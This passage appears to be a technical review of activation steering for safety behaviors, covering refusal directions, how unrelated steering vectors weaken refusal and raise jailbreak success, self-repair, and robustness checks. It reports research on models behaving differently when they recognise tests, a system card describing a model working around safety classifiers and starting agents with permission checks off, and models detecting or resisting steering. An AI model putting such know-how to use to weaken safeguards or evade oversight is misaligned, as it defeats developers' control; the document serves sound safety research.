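- A model may carry a safety behavior in many components at once, so that editing a few of them leaves most of it in place.
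- Errors are costly in both directions, since a model can help with something harmful or turn down a harmless request.
- Rare failures may matter more than the average.
- Training may have put the behavior into particular components.
- An edit made for another purpose may weaken a safeguard that the developer wanted to keep.

Most of the evidence concerns refusal, which researchers have studied far more than the other behaviors.

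### How refusal steering spreads through a model

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between chat models' mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream made models refuse harmless requests, and removing that vector's direction from the stream made them answer harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction controls refusal.

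*What Drives Representation Steering?* traces how such a vector takes effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It treats the layers after the edit as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. The researchers, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, worked as follows:

1. Generate replies with and without steering, and keep the prompts on which steering changed whether the model refused.
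2. At each reply token where the steered and unsteered models prefer different words, use gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the steered choice.
3. Keep the most important connections and reset all the others to their unsteered activations.
4. Measure how much of the steering effect remains.

For the last step, let $m$ be the model's score for the steered word minus its score for the unsteered word. The share of the effect that remains is

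$$F=\frac{m_{\text{kept}}-m_{\text{unsteered}}}{m_{\text{steered}}-m_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with steering and 4.5 when only the kept connections carry the change, then $F = 8.5/10 = 0.85$.

About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect (900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen). The other connections recovered almost nothing by themselves, so refusal steering doesn't seem to have a second, independent route through the model. That counts against the first reason on the list, at least for refusal. But 900 connections is still a lot for a small model, and these results don't suggest that three heads would be enough.

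#### Attention patterns, values and MLPs

The team then blocked one kind of effect at a time. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the model at each new token without steering, saved the attention weights, and used them in the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. They also subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to either the values or the MLPs, which removes only the vector's direct effect on those components.

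The table averages the published results over the three models. Successful steering against refusal gives a high value in the first column, and successful steering toward refusal gives a low value in the second.

| What the team blocked | Harmful requests answered, steering against refusal (%) | Harmless requests answered, steering toward refusal (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7 | 1.7 | – |
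| Attention patterns | 71.3 | 8.0 | 8.83 |
| Values, all effects | 21.3 | 68.3 | 64.00 |
| Values, direct effect | 34.7 | 47.7 | 47.00 |
| MLPs, direct effect | 38.7 | 48.0 | 45.17 |

The losses are differences in percentage points, although the paper gives them as percentages of performance. If the unsteered models answer almost no harmful requests, freezing the attention patterns removed about 14% of the steering effect on those requests, which is still small compared with the other losses.

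The losses add up to more than 100 because the effects depend on one another. If the values and the MLPs could replace each other, blocking the effect on one would weaken steering only a little. Blocking the direct effect on either reduced steering by nearly half, so refusal steering depends on both. A vector added to a few heads can still reach both through the stream. The result therefore supports steering early enough that later values and MLPs can respond, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing the whole stream over heads.

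#### What this implies for query steering

A query edit affects its own head only by changing attention weights, and refusal steering hardly relies on such changes. Steering queries will therefore probably control refusal less effectively than steering values or the residual stream. This is a prediction, because the experiment used a vector from the stream, and a vector computed for the queries might redirect attention in a way that the stream vector doesn't.

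The result also needs testing on other safety behaviors before it is extended to them, because the team studied only refusal, at one layer per model. In the DISCO experiments, query steering lowered power-seeking in Llama more than steering at any other site did. Attention could matter more for the assistant that gives in to objections than it does for refusal, because a model can often recognize a harmful request without comparing it with earlier messages.

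### Several refusal directions and one trade-off

Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in all of them. Every combination of the directions in a set, with nonnegative weights, also controls refusal. The paper calls these sets concept cones.

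*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them moved the model along much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

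A simplified model shows how different directions could lead to the same trade-off. Suppose the model refuses when a score $w\cdot h$ is above zero, where $h$ is an activation and $w$ is the direction that later layers use. Adding a fixed vector changes the score to

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,w\cdot v$$

Steering shifts every request's score by the same amount, so it only moves the refusal threshold. Suppose the model refuses requests that score above 0, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. The model then answers 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. A shift of +1 cuts harmful answers to 0.1% but raises needless refusals to 16%. A shift of −1 does the reverse. Steering along another direction with a different $w\cdot v$ gives the same results at a different strength.

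In this model, no fixed vector can reduce both errors. Adding the vector at a head output, at every value or at the MLP output doesn't help, since each of these edits amounts to adding a fixed vector to the stream. To reduce both errors, the edit has to vary with the request, as it does when Heyman and Vandeputte's trained rule sets the strength from the activation. So for refusal, the two kinds of error are a better reason to change the form of the edit than its site. In real models, which are less simple, a well-chosen fixed vector can sometimes do better than this.

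### Edits that weaken refusal by accident

A developer may weaken refusal without meaning to. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two edits that a developer might want. One made models more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made them reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both added a vector to the residual stream.

Compliance steering and JSON steering both worked as intended, but they also made the models answer more requests harmfully. In Llama 3 8B, compliance steering lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the share of HarmBench requests answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. In Llama 2 7B, JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but raised the share of HarmBench requests answered harmfully from 0% to 11.5%. With an automated jailbreak added, Llama 2 answered 77% of HarmBench requests harmfully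 without steering, 95% with compliance steering, and 89% with JSON steering.

Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the start of the reply. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model usually starts to either refuse or help. A model that opens with a JSON bracket has skipped the usual words of refusal, and it tends to continue without refusing.

Token position therefore matters for safety. A developer could leave the first few tokens of the reply unsteered, although Xiong and colleagues didn't test that. This would work for an edit to something like sentence length, but it would work poorly for JSON, which starts with the first token. It might also work poorly for the assistant, because a reply that gives in often opens with an apology.

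#### An audit of six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a safety audit covering more behaviors, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They then gave the models harmful requests with and without simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually under 15 points, so testing only plain requests would have missed most of the problem.

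Steering toward sycophancy generally made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Our assistant's developer wants to steer away from sycophancy, which should have the opposite effect, so the likelier risk is that the assistant starts refusing harmless requests. In the audit, a vector pointing along the refusal direction sharply increased needless refusals in Qwen models, while one pointing against it reduced them.

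In five of the audit's six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one kind of jailbreak. In the smallest model, it explained almost none. The high figures seem to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that this similarity doesn't predict a vector's effect on refusal. But they scored ordinary replies, while the audit counted successful jailbreaks and, judging by its p-values, used only about nine vectors per model. Similarity may be a good predictor when a jailbreak has already brought the model close to answering, but a developer shouldn't rely on it instead of testing the vector.

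#### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If the overlap caused the whole problem, removing it from the steering vector would solve it. In the audit, this reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 11–25%. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore learn which direction to remove. For a unit vector $r$, the corrected steering vector is

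$$v^*=v-r\,(r\cdot v)$$

They choose $r$ by solving

$$\min_r\ L_{\text{safety}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}}\le\varepsilon,\quad L_{\text{false}}\le 0$$

The safety loss rises when steering makes typical refusal words less likely in the first four tokens of replies to harmful requests. The effect loss measures how far the corrected vector departs from the original on prompts related to the behavior. The last condition is that refusals of harmless requests must not become more likely.

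Removing one direction from a steering vector can be enough to stop it from weakening refusal, even though refusal has several dimensions, because a given vector overlaps with them along only one line. For example, a steering vector might be $(4,-2,-2)$, where the first entry produces the intended behavior and the other two each weaken a separate part of refusal. If the known refusal direction is $(0,1,0)$, removing it leaves $(4,0,-2)$, which still weakens one part of refusal. Removing the direction $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ instead leaves $(4,0,0)$. The direction to remove differs between steering vectors, which may be why a standard refusal direction works poorly.

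Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven jailbreak conditions, including three kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, worst | Qwen2.5-14B, average | Qwen2.5-14B, worst | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
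| None | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Both Qwen models were safer with the corrected vectors than without steering, and Li and Kasneci report little change in needless refusals. So a fixed vector can sometimes reduce one kind of error without adding much of the other, contrary to the simplified threshold model.

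All three studies steered the residual stream, and none compared this with steering attention heads or values. Steering heads isn't automatically safe, because the vector it adds to the stream can also overlap with the refusal direction. In models without Gemma's extra normalization, a developer could sum what the edited heads add to the stream and apply Li and Kasneci's correction to the total. Those heads might not be able to produce the corrected vector, in which case the developer would have to add it to the stream directly.

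### Averages and rare failures

In the Llama results, removing the standard refusal direction lowered the average success rate of attacks from 12.5% to 10.8% but left the worst case at about 51%. The small improvement in the average can mislead developers, because an attacker can choose the attack that still works.

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary comparison of sites to detect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 replies, a developer would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A model that passes all 100 prompts in a test could still have a failure rate as high as 3%.

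None of this favors a particular site, but it means that a ranking of sites by average trait score, such as the trade-off score for personas, may not hold for a safety behavior. It would make more sense to compare sites by their worst results across several attacks, using prompts that make failures more common.

### Where training puts a behavior

If safety training stores refusal in particular components, those would be natural places to intervene. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scored heads by how much they contribute to a model's safety and found that some have a large effect. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had overlapping sets of these heads. One explanation is that fine-tuning uses heads that already respond to harmful content instead of building the behavior somewhere new.

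The forum post on model diffing studies a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. According to the post, the fine-tuning changed the output matrices of the MLPs. A greedy search for parts to patch from the original model covered 224 MLP slices and 784 attention heads, but all 17 units it chose were heads, in layers 12 to 19.

A model judge, which didn't know which method had produced which answer, rated the answers to 36 new medical questions:

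| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Training had apparently not written the behavior into the heads that repaired the model. Across all the units, the size of the weight change correlated slightly negatively with the effect of patching (−0.17). The method is puzzling, though, because the search began by ranking heads and MLP slices by how much fine-tuning had changed their weights, and that change would be zero for every head if fine-tuning had altered only the MLPs. Fine-tuning may have changed attention weights as well, which would make the result less surprising.

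The interventions on the 17 heads and the single direction also differ in method as well as site. Patching inserts the original model's activations at every token, so what it restores can vary from token to token, whereas removing a direction applies the same rule throughout. Patching also requires running both models, so it is more useful for finding components than for controlling a deployed assistant.

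In a Llama model with the same kind of fine-tuning, patching 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original model gave 24.

#### Repairing and causing misalignment

Adding the bad-advice direction to the original Qwen model lowered the number of safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same length lowered it to 12. Only two answers became unsafe, compared with one for the random direction. The author suggests that repairing the fine-tuned model is easier than corrupting the original because the fine-tuned model still contains its original safe behavior.

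*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It also builds vectors from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and finds that they can cause broad misalignment on unrelated tasks. It reports this across several model families, sizes and layers, so it is stronger evidence than a test of 15 medical questions on one model. Adding a single vector to the residual stream can probably make a model misaligned, even if removing a single direction doesn't fully repair a misaligned model.

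#### Sycophancy is harder to remove

The forum post also reports a similar search for sycophancy in a chat model, this time setting components to zero. The search selected nine heads in layers 10 to 16 and three MLP slices. Zeroing them reduced the share of sycophantic choices on two-option questions from 97% to 78%, and accuracy on a set of science questions from 98% to 95%. A linear probe detected the trait most clearly at layer 21, well after the selected heads.

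Twelve components therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the behavior. This is consistent with sycophancy being spread across many parts of the model, so the first reason on the list may hold for sycophancy even though the circuit study is evidence against it for refusal. The result isn't proof, because zeroing a component is a crude edit and answers to the two-option questions may depend on different things than replies in a conversation do.

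Zeroing 17 units to reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together raised the share of answers expressing psychopathy from 9% to 35%, and narcissism from 20% to 36%. The author suspects that the polite assistant character helps suppress these traits. Each score came from about 150 two-option questions on a single model, but the result is a good reason to check for worse behavior when making an assistant less agreeable. It also shows that editing selected components, like editing the stream, can have safety side effects.

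### How laboratories steer awareness of being tested

AI companies use steering to check their own safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers suppress its internal representation of being tested and see how its behavior changes.

In 2026, Anthropic made three mean-difference vectors for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for recognizing a test, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. The team subtracted each vector from the residual stream in every layer. They used a strength of 0.1, which made each subtracted vector a tenth as long as the average activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. The edits accumulate across layers, so if the vectors in ten layers pointed the same way, together they would be about as long as a typical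 activation.

Suppressing these representations made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behavior, with the largest increase in cooperation with human misuse. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Control vectors made from neutral sentences, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Anthropic reported a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

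The increase in cooperation with misuse has two possible explanations. The model may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, or the vectors may have overlapped with refusal, as many unrelated vectors did in the audit by Li and colleagues, and weakened it directly. The second would explain why the effect was largest on a behavior so close to refusal. The neutral control vectors don't rule it out, since they may overlap with refusal much less. A better control would be a vector with the same effect on refusal but no connection to testing.

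The same question arises for *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), which found that steering test awareness changes how often reasoning models comply with harmful requests. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoid the problem by using a harmless behavior. They trained a model to add type hints (notes on the type of data a variable holds) to its code more often during evaluations. A steering vector made from the model before this training caused the trained model to write code during an evaluation as it would in deployment. Type hints have nothing to do with refusal, so the vector must have worked another way, most likely by suppressing awareness of the test.

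Anthropic had earlier steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sparse autoencoder features and with contrasting prompts. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this reduced the model's remarks about being tested and sometimes increased misaligned responses. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that steering against awareness of graders changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 describes white-box checks that translated the model's activations into text. In some transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model either more or less careful, so suppressing that awareness could push behavior in either direction.

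Steering in a laboratory test can have side effects that would be unacceptable in a deployed assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that steering against a bad trait after fine-tuning worked but made the model less intelligent. Even so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced a safeguard that would use hidden methods, including steering vectors, to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models. The company dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong objections, and users now see a switch to another model instead.

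### Is refusal easy to steer anywhere?

The choice of site may hardly matter for refusal. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues could induce refusal by editing all the attention heads, without ranking them. In the circuit study, vectors from three methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90%. Setting a random 40% of a vector's entries to zero preserved most of its effect. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random directions weakened refusal.

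Most of this evidence is about vectors, though, rather than sites. The circuit study compared its three methods at a single layer, the one that worked best for the mean difference. It found that many vectors can act through the same later components, but this does not show that a developer can intervene at any site. The result for random directions may depend on strength, since random vectors barely changed behavior in Ong and colleagues' tests.

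It is also much easier to change how often a model refuses than to make it refuse the right requests. All eleven refusal directions had the same trade-off, and a vector for JSON unintentionally weakened refusal. If almost any edit can change refusal, the size of that change is of little use in choosing a site, and a developer should compare sites by their effect on harmless requests and jailbreaks.

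Sycophancy seems to differ from refusal. In Genadi and colleagues' tests on Llama, steering selected attention heads worked much better than steering the residual stream. Success at a site for refusal is therefore weak evidence about where to steer an assistant that gives in to objections, even though both are safety behaviors.

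## Checking that the control lasts

The developer now has a site, a vector and a strength that stop the assistant from giving in on the test conversations. The control can still fail in use, and a bug is the easiest cause to rule out.

### Edits that never reach the computation

Researchers usually steer a model with a hook, which is code that runs when a chosen part of the model finishes and replaces that part's output. A hook can change nothing without raising an error. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe this problem in SmolVLA, one of the vision-language-action models they studied. These models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. SmolVLA's code calls the parts inside each layer directly and skips the wrapper around them, so a hook on the wrapper doesn't affect what the robot does. The researchers hooked the MLP output instead.

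In ACT, a robot model without language input, injecting activations from another task left the output bit-for-bit identical. Someone who looked only at the success rate might mistake the edit's failure for robustness in the model.

Grant and colleagues tested their hooks with an edit that should do nothing, and confirmed that the output stayed the same. This test catches a hook that corrupts activations, but a disconnected hook would pass it too. To rule that out, the developer should also add a huge vector and confirm that the text becomes incoherent.

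A hook that covers only part of a layer is harder to notice. In one comparison, the SmolVLA hook removed only the MLP's output and left the rest of the residual stream intact. SmolVLA still succeeded in 19–77% of trials, depending on the set of tasks, while zeroing any one layer of X-VLA brought its success rate to 0%. Because of the partial hook, this comparison is weak evidence about which model is more robust.

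Once the edit works, the developer should check that its direction matters. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but it may be too weak, so the controls should also include vectors for unrelated behaviors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering two models toward simple word tasks. In the Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, and four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In the Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three structured vectors that were not for the target task had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random vector as a control, the right vector's effect would have looked specific to its direction.

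### Compensation by later components

When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. This effect is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then

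$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$$

In the first measurements, reported in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7B model as it completed factual statements. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda also found this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes restoring more than was lost.

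Much of this apparent self-repair may come from heads that lower the score of a word the model is already about to produce. Removing an earlier head that promotes the word leaves these heads with less to suppress, so the score falls less than expected even though nothing has taken over the missing head's job. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two such heads explain 39% of the self-repair in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit.

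Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied true/false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of deleting an important neuron's signal, they changed it gradually and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. Within the natural range of activations, the contribution followed a straight line:

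$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. (The team picked components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.)

Compensation can also affect steering, because a steering vector shifts a signal too. Suppose later components offset 40% of any shift. An edit that would lower the log-odds of giving in by 1 without this compensation then lowers them by 0.6, and doubling its strength lowers them by 1.2. Extra strength can therefore overcome this kind of compensation, but it also causes more side effects.

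#### How compensation changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in six Pythia models trained on the same data. The models completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The team zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to cut its lead over the wrong name by 0.5 before any self-repair. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for all of this loss and slightly more. In the 12B model, the lead still fell by 0.38, so the model repaired only about a quarter of the loss.

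One reason is that the smallest model had much more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally reduced the right name's lead by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. A knockout that looks harmless in a small model may therefore damage a larger one. But size alone doesn't predict how much a model restores. McGrath and colleagues' 7B model restored far more than the 12B Pythia model did, though on a different task and with whole layers removed.

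A model can compensate even when nothing has been deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the model's output fell by only 0.54.

#### Narrow and broad edits

A change at one layer can disappear before the output. In a study of merged models, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) erased one component of the activations at depth 8, and by the final layer it had grown back to about 99% of its size. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers several successive layers, partly to stop later layers from undoing the edit. It is plausible that this helps, but any stronger effect could also come from the larger total change to the activations.

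An edit's narrowness here depends on how much of the signal it covers and how many layers it enters. For a fixed vector in Llama, editing heads is equivalent to editing the residual stream, so that choice doesn't make the edit narrower. Control from removing a few heads is less likely to last, because other heads may still carry the same signal.

To check whether later components compensate for the edit, the developer can subtract the unsteered residual stream from the steered one at every later layer and project the difference onto the steering vector. If the projection shrinks with depth and the behavior barely changes, later components are probably canceling the edit. Another test is to add the vector at its usual layer and subtract it at a later one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* did this for four word tasks and found no evidence that the effect quickly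 became self-sustaining, so the vector apparently has to stay in the stream to keep working.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

If a vector raises the log-odds of a good answer by 2 in two thirds of conversations and lowers them by 1 in the rest, the average gain is 1, which hides the failures. The developer can find them only by comparing each conversation with and without steering.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 behaviors in a 7B Llama model and a 14B Qwen model in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For several behaviors, the mean-difference vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Some of the variation came from the answer format. A vector might work better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", or for option A than for option B, even though the team had balanced the formats in the training examples.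 A vector against sycophancy could likewise work mainly where the right answer is "No".

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviors on the same Llama model. Steering shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, and on half of the inputs for the least reliable behavior. Rewriting the prompts used to produce the vectors didn't solve this. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors whose cosine similarities to each other were as low as 0.07, but the vectors worked about equally well on average.

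*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) proposes two diagnostics based on measurements that predicted which behaviors would steer reliably. The first is how closely the differences between individual pairs of activations point the same way as the average difference. The second is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the vector. Braun and colleagues compared behaviors at one fixed layer, so their result helps to judge whether a behavior suits a fixed vector, but not which layer to choose. It therefore doesn't conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the most separable layer can be a bad place to steer.

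#### Removing the most sensitive directions

A small part of the vector may cause much of the trouble. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions in which a tiny change to the vector changes the model's behavior sharply. They define a loss that is low when the model starts its reply with a word typical of the desired behavior, and compute the main directions $e_1,\dots,e_{15}$ of its curvature with respect to the steering vector. They then remove those directions:

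$$v_{\text{clean}} = v-\sum_{i=1}^{15} e_i\,(e_i\cdot v)$$

These directions held 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Even with 5% removed, the cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.95}\approx 0.97$ to the original. But it worked better than the original in all 25 tests on written replies, across three behaviors and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Finding the directions takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

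When the team steered with only the removed part, 53–100% of inputs went the wrong way, depending on the model, behavior and layer. The low end of that range is close to chance. The paper's definition of the rate also counts every prompt where the undesired first word ends up likelier than the desired one, which may include prompts that started that way. The results on written replies are better evidence for the method, but they don't show how many individual replies still got worse, so the developer has to count those.

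### New prompts, longer conversations and other models

Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behavior. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to keep working, but less well on average, especially in the Qwen model. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a problem for the assistant's developer, who most needs the vector when a user is pushing the model into behavior that the original prompts didn't produce.

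Changing the answer labels tests whether the edit affects the task or just certain words. If "A" and "B" swap meanings and a steering vector still pushes the model toward "A", the vector is controlling the letter rather than the answer it stands for. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the unsteered models followed a new assignment of labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with it.

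Edits that copy activations from another run can also carry over unwanted details of that run. Grant and colleagues recorded a robot arm's activations during one task and injected them while the arm had instructions for another. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. When they then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Activations patched from one conversation into another might similarly carry over details, and the developer would notice replies that refer to the wrong subject.

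There is much less evidence about long conversations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists long contexts, multi-turn use and larger models among the things it didn't test, and warns that picking the best layer and strength from a grid may overstate how well steering works in deployment. Query steering can also pull attention away from the tokens a task needs, and settings for selected heads often did badly on new datasets. A test for the assistant should therefore place the user's objection late in a conversation and repeat it several times.

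Switching to a different model means searching for the intervention site again, because the heads behind a persona were spread over more layers in larger models. The control also needs retesting after the same model is compressed, given Gupta and colleagues' results.

### Readable directions that don't steer

Probes can also read signals outside the keys that an edit fails to control, and the result can depend on the edit's layer and strength. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write text by refining it over many steps. Probes can read an estimate of how far the refinement has progressed, but steering that estimate in early layers did nothing. After an edit at layer 6, the probes' readings drifted back until they almost matched the unsteered ones in the final blocks. Steering toward extreme values, however, left a lasting difference.

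In the robot models, the instruction is another signal with little influence. A linear probe on their late layers could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, yet the robots mostly acted on what the camera showed. One model did a task in 97% of 30 trials after being told not to. But steering could still work elsewhere in the model. In four of the five models that take instructions, editing the part that processes language could set the robot's goal without any instruction.

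*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests checking whether the information at a layer is both present and aligned with the model's output. In Gemma 2 2B, its measure of alignment was zero through layer 15 for all five groups of concepts and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A low value is a warning that steering may fail at that layer, but later layers can still turn a direction into a change in the output. Testing a full range of steering strengths is still the surest check. If the text becomes incoherent before the behavior changes, the developer should try another site.

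### Models that detect or resist steering

Some models recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward something unrelated. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with a vector for body positions while it explained probability. The model began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and went back to probability while the steering continued.

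When steered, the 70B model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Size may not be the only reason for the difference. The steered layer was 41% of the way through the 70B model and 48–62% of the way through the others, so the 70B model had a larger share of its layers left in which to recover.

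Much of the recovery seems to be a reaction to the text already in the context. When the team gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did (7–13.5% against 2–3%). But after a natural correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than the recent text alone could explain. Telling the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A similar instruction in a system prompt could therefore weaken an edit that the developer wants. An edit against sycophancy doesn't push the model off topic, so it may cause fewer restarts.

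Models can also pick up information about their own activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences with labels that depended on its own activations along an undisclosed direction. The model learned to label new sentences, and could also write sentences that moved its activations along the direction when asked. It did best with a direction that tracked moral judgments, and better with directions along which its activations vary more. A vector for a recognizable behavior like sycophancy is probably among the easier ones for a model to detect.

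Detecting steering doesn't seem to depend on a few heads. When *Steering Awareness* (2025) removed the five heads that contributed most to detection, at any one layer after the edit, the detection rate changed by less than 3%. None of these studies compared steering the residual stream with steering heads, queries or values, so there is no evidence yet that steering is harder for a model to detect or resist at any one site.

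### A checklist

1. Write a plain system prompt that tells the assistant to keep correct answers and accept valid corrections. Run it through every behavioral test below, because the edit has to beat it.
2. Write the activations back unchanged, which must leave the output identical. Then add a huge vector, which must wreck it.
3. Compare the edit with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated behaviors, all at the same length.
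4. Track the edit through the later layers. If it fades, try several layers at the same total strength.
5. Count the conversations that get worse, with separate counts for correct answers abandoned and valid corrections refused.
6. Change the system prompt, the topic and the answer format, then test at the length of real conversations.
7. Read a sample of replies for restarts and for remarks about something being wrong.
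8. Repeat the tests on the exact model that users will get, after any compression or update.
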